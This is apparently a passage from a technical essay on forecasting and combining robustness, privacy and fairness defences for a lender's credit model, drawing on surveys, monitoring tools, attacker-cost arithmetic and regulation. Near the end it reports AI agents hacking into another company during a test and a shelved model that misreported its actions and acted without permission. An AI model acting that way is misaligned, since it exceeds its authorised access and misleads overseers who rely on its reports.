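Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that adversarial training made it easier to infer whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect risks they weren't designed for, explains why. Ordinary training fits the model to each record. Adversarial training also fits it to altered versions of the record, so one unusual borrower can change the decisions for everyone with similar figures. Some records then have more influence on the model, and the difference between its behaviour on training records and on new ones grows.

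That difference can be large. Among Kim and colleagues' image classifiers, robust accuracy was up to about 70 points higher on training pictures than on test pictures. An attacker can use this gap by attacking a picture and guessing that it was in the training data if the model withstands the attack. For this test,

true-positive rate − false-positive rate = robust accuracy on training data − robust accuracy on new data

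so a gap of 70 points gives the attacker an advantage of 70 points. An attacker who only checks whether the model classifies the unaltered picture correctly has an advantage equal to the ordinary accuracy gap. That was 6.3 points for the ordinary CIFAR-10 model that Jebreel and Sánchez tested. These figures come from different experiments, and a large average advantage doesn't guarantee many detections at a low false-positive rate. Still, they suggest that much of the danger comes from overfitting to attacked records, which a developer can measure.

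Later work supports this. Duddu and colleagues cite a proof that more training data reduces overfitting in adversarial training and, with it, the risk of membership inference. Larger models increase this risk because they can memorise more.

### Private training and smaller groups

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that differentially private training reduced accuracy more for smaller groups than for larger ones. In DP-SGD, both the cap on each record's influence and the added noise can hurt small groups more.

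Suppose 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 past borrowers belong to group B, the rest belong to group A, and the model has a separate weight for each group. In one update, each borrower's record moves their group's weight by 0.5, for a total of 4,500 for group A and 500 for group B. If the noise has a standard deviation of 500, it reverses group B's update about one time in six and group A's almost never. The cap can widen this difference. With a cap of 1, a borrower whose record would have moved the weight by 4 loses three-quarters of their influence, and such borrowers are more common in groups the model fits badly.

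According to Duddu and colleagues, the gap in accuracy grows as ε falls, but it also depends on the network's design. The lender therefore can't calculate the gap from ε alone and has to measure it on the privately trained model.

The survey covers many other interactions. Several of them have exceptions:

| Defence | Reported side effect | Limit or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Private training | Evasion becomes easier | Some training settings produced robust models |
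| Training for equalized odds | Membership inference becomes easier | The effect of demographic parity is unclear |
| Training for demographic parity | Inferring a person's group becomes harder | An attacker who knows the fairness method may still succeed |
| Removing outliers and retraining | Other records become easier to identify | Changing the amount of data or the model's size made no difference |

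Private training can also mask gradients, so a PGD test may overstate how robust the model is. The last row matters to a lender that deletes the records of borrowers most exposed to privacy attacks in order to protect them. The retrained model memorises other borrowers instead, and it may also become less fair if the deleted records come mostly from a minority.

### Predicting side effects from shared causes

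Nobody can test every defence against every risk, so Duddu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the defences' side effects. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation underlie most of these effects. They measure overfitting by the generalisation gap, and memorisation of a single record by how much adding it to the training data changes the probability of a correct answer.

The survey names eight factors that influence one or both:

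- the amount of training data
- how many rare cases the data contains
- the number of input fields
- how far the model relies on stable features, which keep their meaning when conditions change
- how smooth the training objective is
- how much the model's behaviour differs between datasets, groups or models
- how far training records lie from the decision boundary
- the model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters

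For each defence and each risk, the survey records whether it rises or falls with a factor. If a defence and a risk both rise with a factor, or both fall with it, the factor suggests that the defence increases the risk. Otherwise it suggests a decrease. Applied to adversarial training and membership inference, this gives:

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect |
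|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of training data | Rises | Falls | Lower risk |
| Rare cases | Falls | Rises | Lower risk |
| Reliance on stable features | Rises | Falls | Lower risk |
| Distance from the boundary | Rises | Falls | Lower risk |
| Different behaviour on members and non-members | Rises | Rises | Higher risk |
| Capacity | Rises | Rises | Higher risk |

Four of the six factors lead to the wrong prediction. The guideline gives the right answer only because an expert can choose a dominant factor, which for inference attacks is usually the difference in behaviour. The other factors mislead partly because two things that each correlate with a third may not correlate with each other. For example, adversarial training works better with more data, but using it doesn't give the lender more data.

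Duddu and colleagues report that their guideline agrees with most of the published results, but this is a weak test because they built the guideline from the same literature. The guideline also doesn't cover how private training affects fairness, because its factor for rare cases concerns rare classes, and members of a minority group may not belong to a rare class.

The first of two new predictions tested on census data was that training for fairness would make it harder to reconstruct a person's details from the model's output. With ten input fields, fairness training raised the ratio of favourable predictions between the sexes from 30% to 91%, and the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. The model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 fields, as expected, fairness training made no significant difference to the attack.

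The second prediction was that publishing explanations of decisions would reveal facts about the training data as a whole. In one test, an attacker used one type of explanation to guess whether women made up half or a tenth of the data. The attacker was right 81% of the time with 15 fields and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with 35. The team concluded that more fields reduce the leak. Yet in their experiment on model size, the attacker was right 70% of the time against the same network with all 42 fields. The guideline predicted the direction of both effects but not their size, which a forecaster also needs.

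### Testing combinations of defences

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, instead consider where each defence acts in the development process and whether it relies on a weakness that a later defence removes. For example, a company can watermark its model by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, which it can later use to prove ownership. The watermark is a harmless backdoor, so a later step that removes backdoors may remove it too.

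Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, built a system that runs combinations of defences instead of predicting their effects. Of the 35 published defences they started with, 11 had no public code, four were for tabular data, and six had bugs the team couldn't fix. They integrated 11 of the remaining 14 and ran more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10 with a small network. They counted a conflict if any measure got worse by more than 2%.

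Of the 15 pairs compared with earlier findings, eight conflicted. These eight included all six pairs with a defence against evasion, two of which combined that defence with differential privacy.

The comparison also allows a rough check of the 2024 prediction method, which assessed 11 of these pairs. For one pair, its designers predicted no conflict but then found one in their own experiment. If their published conclusions on the other ten match their predictions, the method agreed with Sharma and colleagues on seven of the 11. All four errors were missed conflicts, and the method predicted only two of the six in total. Differences in tools and data may explain some of the disagreement, but a lender relying on the method would have been wrongly told there was no conflict more often than wrongly warned of one.

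The order of defences also mattered. In some combinations, filtering out unusual training records before adding a watermark gave better results than filtering afterwards, probably because filtering later discards some of the watermark records. Sharma and colleagues also report that the stage at which a defence is applied matters. Filtering outliers before training worked well with adversarial training, while a defence against poisoned data applied after training conflicted with it. But the second defence prunes the network instead of filtering data, so the method could explain the difference rather than the stage.

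In a combination of five defences, adding a tool that only explains the model's decisions improved measured robustness by more than 5%. Such a tool shouldn't change the model, so some of the reported interactions may be variation between runs.

The study has larger gaps for a lender. Its privacy setting was an ε of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy. The team surveyed five fairness defences, but the published results include none of them. It dropped four because they were designed for tabular data, the kind lenders use.

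### Are the conflicts inherent?

In *Position*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue that privacy, fairness and robustness can conflict because each requires a different kind of invariance. Privacy requires the model to stay nearly the same when one person's record changes. Fairness requires its decisions to stay the same when a protected characteristic changes, and robustness requires its performance to hold up when conditions change. They argue that these requirements can also conflict with accuracy, because a model can gain accuracy from any correlation that helps it predict.

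A lender that refuses everyone meets all three requirements, so they don't contradict one another in general. No alteration to an application or a training record changes any decision, and both groups have the same approval rate. Half of the lender's 1,000 test applicants would default, so accuracy is 50% with or without an attack, which is within the range of 45% to 57% calculated earlier for the real model's robust accuracy. The conflict appears only when the lender also wants to make useful loans. Duddu and colleagues cite results that group fairness and differential privacy cannot both be achieved, but any such proof must assume some minimum usefulness, because refusing everyone satisfies both.

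Binkyte and colleagues propose using causal models to reduce the conflicts. A causal model maps which factors influence which others, so a developer can remove an unfair or unreliable influence and keep the rest. They tested this by predicting which of 6,000 simulated patients would return to hospital. Age affected the outcome legitimately through laboratory results and unfairly through insurance type. A model that used only the laboratory results and the hospital did best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. Another method, which used less causal knowledge but trained on more simulated hospitals, did best on robustness.

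The simulation shows that a conflict can disappear when the developer knows the true causes, but it was an easy case. The researchers gave the model the correct causal map. They also measured both unfairness and privacy loss through insurance type, so removing that one field improved both. They acknowledge these limits and that some conflicts may have no solution.

Robustness in the simulation also meant that the model worked at a new hospital, with nobody trying to deceive it. A causal model could still be easy to attack. For example, a causal lending model would use income because income affects whether people repay, but an applicant could overstate their income on the form.

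Another response is to choose a better model from the many that are about equally accurate. Researchers call these a Rashomon set. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study what happens if a company switches to another member of the set after someone attacks the first. They prove that

| error of new model − error of old model | ≤ share of attacked cases on which they disagree

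The lender's model was wrong on 37% of the altered applications in the first attack test. If a replacement gives a different decision on 10% of them, its error rate is between 27% and 47%. Some difference is therefore necessary for an improvement but doesn't guarantee one. In experiments with small decision trees, the trees that differed most from the attacked one generally withstood the attack better.

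However, the attacker can also study the replacement. Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many different trees at once takes a lot of computation and may sometimes be impossible, but a patient attacker could attack them one at a time. Releasing more models also creates a privacy problem. The team trained sets of trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately from varied trees than from similar ones. Having varied models helps the lender recover from an attack, but publishing them can expose its borrowers' data.

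Hsu and colleagues also cite evidence that these sets contain trees as robust, fair or stable as models trained specifically for that property. But the researchers tested each property separately, so the most robust tree may not be the fairest.

The lender cannot tell from either argument how severe the conflict will be in its own data. It could find out by training a range of candidate models and measuring the robustness, privacy and fairness of each. It would then need to test the model it selects on new applicants, because if 20 unsuitable models each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

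### The arithmetic of a joint claim

Suppose the lender has settled on one final model and has three forecasts for it, each with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being wrong, so

P[ all three hold ] ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 85%

The cautious figure doesn't assume that the forecasts are independent. The probability that all three forecasts hold would be 0.95³, or 85.7%, if they were independent, and 95% if they always failed together. The lender therefore loses little by using the cautious figure.

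To be 95% confident that its claims about robustness, privacy and fairness are all correct, a forecast could allow each claim a 1.67% chance of being wrong. This would require more testing. Under the rule of three, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. With the stricter allowance, the 3 becomes about 4.1, so supporting the same limit would take about 37% more failure-free tests. Longer lists of claims are harder to support, and for 20 forecasts at 95% confidence each, the same calculation gives a lower limit of zero on the confidence that all 20 are correct.

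The calculation is useful only if every forecast is for the same model. Suppose the lender tests a model for robustness, retrains it for privacy and tests its privacy, then retrains it for fairness and tests its fairness. The probability that all three forecasts are correct may still be at least 85%, but each is for a different model, and only the fairness forecast is for the one in use.

Differential privacy is a partial exception. Its guarantee still holds if the lender changes a privately trained model without using the borrowers' records again, because an attacker with the model could have made the same change. But using those borrowers' repayment records to adjust each group's threshold would need its own privacy accounting.

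The forecasts must also assume the same attackers. Duddu and colleagues describe poisoning attacks that add mislabelled records to make a model leak more private information without lowering its accuracy. A privacy forecast that assumes clean training data doesn't cover these attacks, even if the lender has a separate forecast for poisoning. If the joint claim is meant to cover an attacker who can both add training records and query the model, the lender has to poison the training data and then test the final model's privacy.

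## From a tested model to a deployed decision system

Most of the forecasts so far concern the lender's model, but applicants deal with the whole decision system, which also includes data suppliers, identity checks, a threshold and staff. A forecast that is right about the model can therefore be wrong about the system. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) criticises the usual way of writing threat models because it covers only the model, which is one component of a much larger system.

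### From application form to appeal

Suppose someone applies for a loan, and outside suppliers such as a credit bureau add the applicant's debts and past defaults to the form. The lender tested its model on stored records, and live data can differ from those records even without an attack. If the connection to the bureau fails and the system records the missing number of defaults as zero, an applicant with three defaults appears to have none. A robustness test that let applicants overstate their income by 10% would not cover this failure.

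The lender then checks that the applicant is the person named on the form. If the check misses an impostor, the model's robustness does not matter. A fraudster who applies in the name of a creditworthy stranger can enter the stranger's true figures. The model correctly predicts that the stranger would repay, and the fraudster takes the money. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes the general point that attackers can do more than generate adversarial inputs.

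Next, the model calculates a score and the lender compares it with the threshold. Changing the threshold can invalidate a certificate even if the lender doesn't retrain the model. In the two-field formula used earlier to explain certificates, the model refuses an applicant who scores −0.3, and permitted misstatements can raise that score to at most −0.17. If the lender lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.2 to gain customers, it still refuses this applicant at −0.3, but a permitted misstatement can now win the loan.

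Staff who review the doubtful cases can make the system better or worse than the model alone. Suppose the model alone would decide 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, including 60 of the 100 that staff review. If the reviewers decide 80 of those 100 correctly, the system's accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. If they are swayed by tidy paperwork and decide only 50 correctly, it falls to 89%. Reviewers may be more likely to approve a fraudster with good forgeries than an honest applicant with messy records.

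Finally, the applicant learns the decision. A refusal letter that gives "debts too high for income" as the reason helps honest applicants see what to improve, but it also shows dishonest ones which figure to falsify. Applicants who appeal get a second attempt, perhaps with a different reviewer. The lender can make probing harder by hiding which stage caused a refusal, but it can't hide the refusal itself. Apruzzese and colleagues describe other systems as "invisible" because the people affected may not know whether, when or why anything happened.

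The outcomes then become training data for the next model. This data leaves out the people the lender refused, and it may record a loan taken out in someone else's name as a default by that person.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues, who included staff from Meta and two security companies, looked for evidence of how people attack systems in use. They found no incident involving adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In a 2023 talk, they reported that the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages in July 2022 alone. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers closely examined a small sample of the others and found simple tricks that had been known for decades, with no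 sign that anyone had used gradients.

That doesn't prove nobody does. A carefully optimised page might make the detector confidently wrong, so the page would never reach the pile of uncertain cases. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot settle the question.

Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the detector by querying it repeatedly. They say deep learning is mostly useful in the last layer, which few events reach. A spammer has to get past all four layers and does not learn the result immediately. In practice, the earlier layers may stop an attack that fools the last model in a laboratory.

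Published research rarely reflects these conditions. Of the 88 papers on attacks or defences that the team found at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used benchmarks. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's labour.

The labour costs of fraud may since have fallen. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, while working on a cybersecurity test. Software that can break into a company could also do some of the work that a fraudster would otherwise have to do or pay for, although nobody in this case was trying to commit fraud and it did not involve lending.

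### What an attack is worth

A fraudster who wants money will compare the likely gain with the cost. Let *n* be the number of applications, *s* the chance that one succeeds, *G* the gain from a success, *c* the cost of each application and *K* the cost of developing the method. Then

expected profit = *n* × (*s* × *G* − *c*) − *K*

Suppose a fraud ring spends £4,000 learning to forge bank statements. Each application costs £60 for a stolen identity and someone's time, and a successful one brings in £5,000. A fifth of the applications pass the identity check. The model approves 60% of those, and reviewers let through half of the ones it approves, so *s* is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6%. On average, the ring makes 0.06 × £5,000 − £60 = £240 per application, so it recovers its £4,000 after 17 applications.

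| Change to the example | Success rate | Average profit per application | Applications needed to recover the development cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | £240 | 17 |
| Model approves 30% instead of 60% | 3% | £90 | 45 |
| Identity check passes 4% instead of 20% | 1.2% | £0 | No number is enough |
| Reviewers defer to the model and pass 90% | 10.8% | £480 | 9 |
| Method costs £400 to develop | 6% | £240 | 2 |

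Halving the model's error rate on forged applications means the fraud takes longer to become profitable, while the better identity check makes it unprofitable. A lender that measured only robust accuracy would have missed the more effective improvement. Multiplying the rates is also valid only if each one is measured on the applications that reach that stage. Forgeries that fool the model may be more likely than average to fool reviewers too.

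Limiting attempts reduces *n*. If the lender can recognise applications made with the same method and block them after ten, the ring loses £1,600 on average. A limit of one application per person doesn't achieve this, because the ring has many identities.

This calculation helps estimate *a*, the share of applications that come from attackers, which an attack test can't measure. It also shows when the estimate could suddenly become wrong. With the ten-application block, the ring breaks even if the method costs £2,400, so the lender could forecast few attacks of this kind while the method costs more than that, and watch the price. If somebody starts selling ready-made forgeries for £200, the forecast no longer applies, even though the model hasn't changed. The calculation also leaves out people who don't care about profit, such as someone desperate for one loan.

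The number of queries an attack needs is a poor measure of how much time or money it takes. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. At £60 per application, 320 attempts would cost £19,200, so an attacker would need about four successful £5,000 loans to recover that. If the lender also runs a free online eligibility checker based on the same model, the attacker can practise there instead, so a query limit has to cover every route to the model.

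### Watching the system in use

A lender can check some of its forecasts by monitoring decisions as it makes them. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool that looks for similar inputs with different outputs. For a distance limit ε on inputs and δ on outputs, a run of decisions passes if every pair *x*, *x′* in it satisfies

distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε implies distance(*f(x)*, *f(x′)*) ≤ δ

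The same rule covers robustness, where *x′* is an altered version of *x*, and individual fairness, where *x* and *x′* are two similar people. The monitor works as follows:

1. Store every input and the decision on it.
2. When a new input arrives, find all earlier inputs within ε.
3. If any of them received a decision more than δ away, raise an alarm and show those cases to a person.

The tool needs no access to the model's weights. The simplest version compares each new application with every old one. After a million applications with 20 fields each, that takes 20 million comparisons of single numbers, which is manageable for a lender. The researchers also developed faster searches and ran them on a sequence of 10.5 million decisions.

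The robustness experiments ran models from the RobustBench leaderboard on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. The table compares the share of violations the monitor found with the difference between clean and robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for what appear to be the same models.

| Model | Clean minus robust accuracy | Violations found by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8 points | 94.8% |
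| CIFAR-10, best defended | 20.0 points | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, best defended | 32.6 points | 31.6% |

Gupta and colleagues print these rates as 0.948, 0.196 and 0.316 under a heading that suggests percentages, but their match with the leaderboard implies they are fractions. Measurements made in advance predicted the monitored rates to within about one percentage point.

This is a much easier test than real use, because the researchers supplied the attacks and kept them within the leaderboard's limit. It confirms that a robustness score carries over when the attacks stay the same. Live systems are less predictable, as the factor-of-21 error in Williams and colleagues' forecasts showed.

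The results also give reason not to rely on robust training alone. It reduced violations, but the defended models still had many. In the fairness experiments, which used standard datasets about people, only a few models had no violations.

The monitor would be good at catching people who probe the lender's model. If someone reports an income of £28,000, then £29,000, then £30,000, and finally gets a loan, the last two applications would raise an alarm because they are almost identical but received opposite decisions. The monitor would miss a fraudster who submits one false application that resembles no other. It would also raise false alarms around the threshold, because two honest applicants with scores of 649 and 651 may have almost identical forms and receive opposite decisions. Gupta and colleagues prove that a run without violations doesn't show that the model is robust to inputs it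 hasn't yet seen. Monitoring can support the continuing search for new attacks that Vassilev recommends, but it can't replace that search.

### Copies and retrained models

Lenders rarely keep one model for long. In *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) give the example of a bank's credit-scoring model, M1, that performs well but discriminates against some subgroups. The bank trains M2 on the same data with different settings, and M3 with the original method on data from a local branch. Ceragioli and Primiero treat M2 and M3 as copies of M1 and ask how much of its trustworthiness each keeps. They define four grades of trustworthy copy, based on how many of the original's outputs the copy preserves and how similar the outputs are.

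They also cite an earlier result about inexact copies of computer programs. If the original breaks a safety rule, the copy breaks it too, but the copy may also break a rule the original obeys. This makes sense for a copy that can do everything the original does and perhaps more, but a retrained model can lose old behaviour as well as gain new behaviour, so retraining might remove M1's discrimination. The useful part for the lender is that a retrained model may not keep the original's good record.

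Agreement on ordinary applications is not enough either. Suppose the lender retrains its two-field formula and gets

score = 1.6 × income − 0.5 × debt + 0.35

The applicant with an income of −0.25 and a debt of 0.2 now scores −0.15, and the model still rejects the application. But misstatements of 0.1 can now raise the score by 0.21 instead of 0.13, which is enough to get the loan. Comparing the two models' decisions on unaltered forms would show no change for this applicant.

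Retraining can also make an attack designed around the old model less effective. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that keep changing. The lender therefore has reason to expect some attacks to become less effective, but it still doesn't know how robust its new model is.

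A forecast for a year of monthly retraining has to cover twelve models. If each model's forecast has 95% confidence, the arithmetic used for the joint claim about robustness, privacy and fairness guarantees only 40% confidence that all twelve hold. Raising that to 95% would take about 83% more failure-free cases in each month's test. A lender that can't test that many cases could retrain less often, or make a forecast that lasts only until the model is replaced.

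### Three ways to combine the evidence

By now the lender has attack tests, certificates, privacy audits, fairness measurements and estimates of attackers' costs. Somebody has to decide whether these results are good enough.

A *trust score* turns everything into one number. Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, in *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, score a model from 1 to 5 on fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. They then take a weighted average, with equal weights unless the user changes them. They tried it on two models that detect cyberattacks on small devices:

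| Model | Accuracy | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Second | 87% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The scores show that the more accurate model is weaker in other ways, but they are hard to interpret. The first model's fairness score is based only on underfitting, overfitting and the balance of classes in the data, none of which compares groups of people. The second model's fairness score also includes two measures that do compare groups. The robustness tests measure how large the successful alterations were but not how often attacks succeeded, so a model that fails on 1% of attacked cases can get the same result as one that fails on all of them.

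Averaging adds a problem that better measurements wouldn't solve. Suppose the lender is choosing between two systems:

| System | Fairness | Explainability | Robustness | Accountability | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.0 | 1 |
| B | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

System A has a higher average than system B, even though anyone can get a loan from A by changing one field. With a pass mark of 3.9, the lender would accept A and reject B. On a scale from 1 to 5, the worst possible result on one quality lowers the average by at most four times that quality's weight, or one point here. Giving robustness a weight of 40% and the others 20% each would lower A's average to 3.4, but A would still pass if the mark were 3. The lender can avoid this problem by setting a minimum for each quality and using the average only to compare systems that meet every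 minimum.

The *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating security products, require the developer to write a security target that lists the threats, the assumptions about where people will use the product, and the functions that counter each threat. An independent laboratory tests these claims, and a certification body checks the laboratory's work. The laboratory judges an attack's difficulty by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. This is closer to the fraud ring's calculation than a count of queries is. The standard's assurance levels, from 1 to 7, describe how thorough the evaluation was, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a safer product.

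The certificate covers one version in one configuration, so a lender that retrains its model monthly would soon be using an uncertified version. Evaluators also need a description of correct behaviour, which a lender can give for its identity check but not for its predictions of who will repay. Mreža's *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, a Croatian trade report, summarises a warning from RUSI, a London think tank, that outside testers of advanced models work with inconsistent standards and unclear terms. RUSI also warned that each new tester with access to a model creates another opportunity for theft or misuse.

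An *assurance case* is a structured argument that leads from evidence to a claim. Engineers use such cases for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The lender's might look like this:

- **Claim:** for six months after launch, forged applications will obtain a loan in no more than 2% of attempts.
- **Evidence:** staff sent 1,000 forged applications through the whole system and obtained 12 loans. That is 1.2%, with a 95% upper limit of about 1.9%.
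- **Assumptions:** criminals' forgeries are no better than the staff's, the lender keeps the same threshold, and it repeats the test after retraining.

A critic can challenge each line. If the staff made their forgeries in an afternoon and criminals spend weeks on theirs, the first assumption fails, and good evidence on fairness can't make up for it.

People can write an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died, although the aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had already assumed the Nimrod was safe, and had missed the hazards that destroyed it. An assurance case therefore needs a reviewer whose job is to look for flaws in it.

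| Method | What happens to one serious weakness | What happens after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted trust score | Good results elsewhere can hide it | Someone recalculates the score |
| Common Criteria evaluation | It can block the certificate if it falls within the security target | The new version needs a fresh assessment |
| Assurance case | It breaks the argument, if a reviewer finds it | Someone checks which evidence and assumptions still hold |

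For a lender that retrains often, the assurance case is the best fit, with minimum scores and laboratory tests as part of its evidence.

### What NIST and the EU require

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises organisations to measure performance under conditions similar to those in deployment, and to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the system was developed. It also covers security, privacy and fairness, and calls for monitoring after launch. One of its more useful recommendations is to record the risks that the organisation can't or won't measure. For the lender, the repayment record of people it refuses belongs on that list. The framework sets no pass mark and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

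Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, their defences must address poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect, which is in effect a forecast. But the Act doesn't prescribe a number, a confidence level or a threat model, and an auditor would need all three to check the forecast.

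Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but systems that detect financial fraud do not. The lender's two models may therefore face different rules, even if the same fraudster attacks both. The lender can assess its own credit model without an outside laboratory. If it plans for retraining in its original assessment and documents the changes it expects, those changes don't require a new assessment.

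An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. European standards bodies are responsible for the technical detail. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally adopted for this purpose can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, it has to argue for its own definition of "appropriate", and an assurance case would be a natural way to do so.

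### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a new language model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests (carried by CNA: *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision that day.

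The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two areas. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mint also quotes her on the trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. OpenAI did not let the improvements offset the two failures, although an average score might have.

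The decision shows that pre-release tests can stop a launch, but it doesn't confirm the forecast, because nobody will see how the model would have behaved with the public. These reports also don't give the failure rates or the pass mark. The tests covered the model's conduct, not its resistance to attackers.

A release decision does not cover all the risk either. Many of the known security incidents involving OpenAI's agents came from internal models that the company never intended to release. For systems that can act on their own, a forecast has to be ready before the developer's staff start using them.
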